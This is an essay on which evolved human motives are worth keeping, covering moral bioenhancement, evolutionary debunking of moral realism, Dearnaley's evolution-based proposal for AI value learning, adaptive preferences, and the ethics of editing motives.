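Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* that keeping some evolved motives has become dangerous. People evolved in small groups, where one person could harm only a few others. They care most about those close to them and about the near future, they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and they are hardly more moved by a thousand deaths than by ten. Today a few people with an engineered virus might kill millions, and billions can damage the climate without any of them feeling responsible. Moral education works slowly, so Persson and Savulescu want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

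In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, this is a changed trade-off. The diagnosis is convincing, but the treatment is much less so. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, was an early hope, but in experiments with Dutch men, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it increased favouritism towards their own group. Other researchers have since questioned whether oxytocin sprays reliably affect social behaviour. The treatment would also have to work on nearly everyone to prevent a deliberate attack. If it worked on 99.9% of eight billion people, eight million would be unaffected. It would be better suited to climate change, where a small shift in the average person could help.

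The philosopher John Harris objected that people who can't choose to do wrong aren't free and deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu replied that some people already find it unthinkable to hurt anyone, and nobody regards them as less free than a bully. Their reply seems right for a drug that makes people care more about others, but it wouldn't justify a device that stepped in whenever someone was about to commit a crime.

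### Does evolution undermine moral truth?

Arguments about what people ought to keep assume that people can tell good motives from bad ones. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution makes this ability hard to explain under *moral realism*, the popular view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She asked how the influence of natural selection is related to those truths if it has strongly shaped people's moral judgements.

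A realist might say that natural selection has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. If so, selection could have pushed people towards that truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compared letting selection shape our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes.

Alternatively, a realist might say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thought a biological explanation was simpler. Parents who felt that they should look after their children did so, which helped the children survive. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct, so moral truth adds nothing to it.

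Street concluded that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, not that nothing matters. A mother who accepts the argument can go on loving her children, since her reasons never depended on a truth independent of everyone's attitudes. The argument is as much a problem for someone who says that parental love is objectively right as for someone who says that it is an objectively unjustified prejudice.

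Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, examines several replies to Street's argument. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution discredits most ordinary moral beliefs, but they make an exception for *universal benevolence*, the principle that everyone has a reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. They think people discovered it by reasoning, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured it. Cofnas responds that evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs mostly describe what could have happened. If that is enough to discredit a belief, universal benevolence is discredited as well, because he gives such an explanation for it. If it isn't enough, Street's argument fails too.

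Michael Huemer argues that societies have been converging on liberal values because people are gradually recognising that those values are correct. Cofnas's alternative explanations are that many people benefit from liberal rules and that peaceful, prosperous societies make it easier to feel empathy for others. The convergence itself is doubtful, given Jackson and Medvedev's evidence that countries' values have moved apart.

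David Enoch's reply is more direct. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, which favours beliefs that help people survive, will tend to favour true moral beliefs, and there is no coincidence left to explain. Critics object that this takes a moral truth for granted. Enoch's defenders can answer that people also have to rely on their eyesight to test it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written several pieces against moral realism, notes that it is also hard to explain how people have access to mathematical truths, and that whatever explains this might make morality less mysterious.

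Another response is to question how much evolution explains. A tendency to avoid sex with childhood companions differs from a rule against sex with siblings, and a private aversion doesn't explain why people condemn the behaviour in others. Cofnas thinks these gaps weaken many evolutionary explanations of moral rules, including the ones Street uses. He prefers the theory that early human groups deliberately made and enforced rules for their common good, and that this in turn shaped people's genes. If the rule makers had known moral truths, human intuitions could have evolved to reflect some of that knowledge. Cofnas considers this possible but unlikely, and rejects moral realism because science can explain moral beliefs without it.

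### Dearnaley's proposal

AI researchers who want a system to learn human values have to tell it what to look for. Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations people have about which outcomes they prefer. He intends this to replace coherent extrapolated volition, which he finds too vague. His definition covers both what individuals want for themselves, such as all the money in every bank in town, and the evolved compromises that let people live together, such as a sense of fairness.

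These values wouldn't settle every choice. Consider three futures: everyone lives under strict rules, everyone lives with more freedom, or everyone dies. Evolved intuitions put extinction last but needn't rank the other two. An AI could prefer either of those two and still respect human values, as long as it ranked extinction below both. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a *partial ordering*. Dearnaley thinks it leaves room for different cultures to live by different rules.

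Dearnaley avoids Hume's gap by treating "human values" as a scientific description, without claiming that those values are right. But an AI needs a reason to act on that description, and the lack of one becomes a problem when he discusses error. He regards a want as a mistake if it is *maladaptive*, meaning it lowers a person's chances of passing on their genes, and he gives overeating sugar as an example. By that standard, using contraception is often a mistake too, but most people who use it would disagree. He also considers concern for the welfare of AI systems maladaptive, because people build these systems and they don't evolve. Someone who thinks a system might be able to suffer will want to know whether it can, and the effect of their concern on human reproduction doesn't answer that question.

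Dearnaley asks what an AI should do about people who eat themselves into diabetes, and admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really provide an answer. He falls back on a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which people are also "more evolved". He therefore relies on reflection to settle the difficult cases and uses evolution mainly as a starting point.

In the comments, one reader objected that human values include ambition and a desire to dominate, which nobody should want in a powerful AI. The reader also thought that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, and that values drawn from evolution would favour a person's own tribe. Dearnaley replied that he meant the values that nearly everyone shares. This helps answer the objection about ambition, since few people want to be dominated, but loyalty to one's own group may be as widely shared as fairness.

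In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) count debunking arguments like Street's among the best evidence-based arguments for changing people's values, and say they affect even how researchers should frame the problem of aligning AI. If some evolved values deserve less trust because of their origin, it is odd to choose values because they evolved. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment over relying on a single view.

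### Why is impatience a bias and parental love a value?

In 2011 XiXiDu asked how to decide which evolved traits to keep, if evolution produced both hyperbolic discounting and the things people care about. The answer has to depend on something other than whether a trait evolved.

One candidate is consistency. A person with hyperbolic discounting prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then changes their mind when the day comes. This doesn't happen to someone who values a reward of size A after D days at

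V = A × dᴰ

where d is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each day of delay. If d is 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, and the person still prefers the $100. They are very impatient but never contradict themselves. Consistency therefore counts against changing one's mind, and not against impatience itself.

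Another candidate is false belief. A mother's love might lead her to believe wrongly that her tone-deaf son is a brilliant singer. Someone could correct her opinion of his singing without making her love him any less, so her love is not itself a bias, even though it caused one.

It can also be hard to tell whether people discount the future out of impatience or out of love for their family. Someone may care less about people born in two hundred years because they are distant relatives, rather than because they will live later. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this *discounting for kinship* and discusses whether it could justify giving less weight to future generations. He defends it against some objections but finds several apparent limits.

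A more general test is whether people still approve of a desire after thinking about it. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of the customers accepted it. Accepting would make little sense unless they expected to be tempted to spend the money and wanted to resist. By contrast, few parents would probably want help to stop loving their children.

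The other 72% turned the account down. Some may not have needed it, some may not have noticed they had a problem, and some may have been happy to spend. On this test, the same impatience can be a bias in one person and a preference in another. The test therefore doesn't give a fixed list of biases, but it fits the way people talk about each other's habits.

Reflection can go wrong too. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides he ought to turn Jim in, and finds he can't. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show how sympathy can be better than a person's principles. Huck's considered opinion came from a slaveholding society, and his sympathy, which probably owed more to evolution, was the better guide.

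Perhaps Huck hadn't reflected enough, and would have sided with his sympathy if he had questioned what he had learned about slavery. Even then, someone would have to choose what Huck learns before he reflects, as with Fred. Reflection also relies on standards that people evolved or learned. People can't judge all of these standards from outside at once. They can only question some while relying on others, as Huck might have questioned slavery while relying on his feeling for Jim.

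### Is an acquired value less one's own?

XiXiDu contrasted facts about people's cultural development with facts "about us", as if what people learn from others belonged to them less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would have disagreed. In a 1971 paper, he compared two drug addicts who both want the drug, but one hates wanting it and the other is glad to want it. Frankfurt thought a desire is fully a person's own when they want it to move them to act, so the craving belongs more fully to the willing addict than to the unwilling one.

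On this account, it doesn't matter where the desire came from. A man who refuses pork and is glad that he does has made the taboo his own, although his parents taught it to him. Jealousy evolved, but a husband who is ashamed of his jealousy may feel that it isn't really his own.

If we ignore where a desire came from, we can miss that a cult implanted both the desire and the person's approval of it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster therefore looked at how people come to have their desires. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately learning to like what one has, as when a pianist with injured hands sets out to love teaching.

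Adaptive preferences can hide serious deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen described a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows reported poor health. The widows were probably no healthier, but they may have expected so little that they didn't think their condition worth mentioning.

One way to check for an adaptive preference is to offer people what they say they don't want. If a woman who says she never wanted an education enrols as soon as a school admits her, her earlier answer reflected her options. If she still refuses after seeing what other women gain from school, there is less reason to doubt her. The check can fail because someone who has gone without something for decades may be unable to enjoy it. But it can be used on evolved wants as well as learned ones. A man who grew up in danger may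 put security above everything because of a flexible evolved response to danger. Once he is safe, he can still ask whether he wants to live that way.

### When people can edit their motives

Technology has started to change what people want as well as what they can get. In a 2025 trial with 48 adults who had alcohol problems, Christian Hendershot and colleagues found that semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, reduced craving for alcohol. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported that a Dutch man with electrodes in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder had become a devoted fan of Johnny Cash, whose music had never interested him much. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

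His new taste passes Frankfurt's test if he was glad to have it, yet it depended on a battery, much as an appetite can depend on a weekly injection. This dependence may matter less than it seems, since many ordinary wants depend on hormones that people didn't choose. It matters more if the treatment also makes people approve of it, as a cult can. Their opinion before they start and during a break would then be better evidence than their opinion while taking it.

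A long series of approved changes can also lead somewhere nobody at the start would have accepted. Suppose each generation finds jealousy slightly too strong and reduces it by 10%. After ten generations, about 35% of the original strength remains (0.9¹⁰). If Fukuyama is right that jealousy and love go together, much of the love may have gone too, and people who feel little of it might not miss it. The goal preservation argument is little help here, because each step is small and serves other things people want at the time.

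Changing other people's motives raises the question of power. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that learned to shape human nature and so decided what all its descendants would value. Lewis accepted that parents and teachers had always tried to influence the young. But he compared traditional teachers to birds teaching their young to fly, and the planners who would reshape human nature to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He thought only a belief in objective moral values could keep these planners from becoming tyrants. Carlsmith discusses the book because people who design powerful AI systems could end up in a similar position to the planners.

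That is too pessimistic if people can agree on limits without agreeing about moral realism. Many who reject objective values still object to being bred for someone else's purposes, and can see why their grandchildren would. If human nature is left alone, those grandchildren won't choose their motives either, but no earlier person will have chosen for them. An adult who takes a drug to eat less can stop if she dislikes the effect. But if parents edited an embryo to be less competitive, their daughter would have no earlier self to compare herself with, and she would have to judge their decision with the temperament they gave her.
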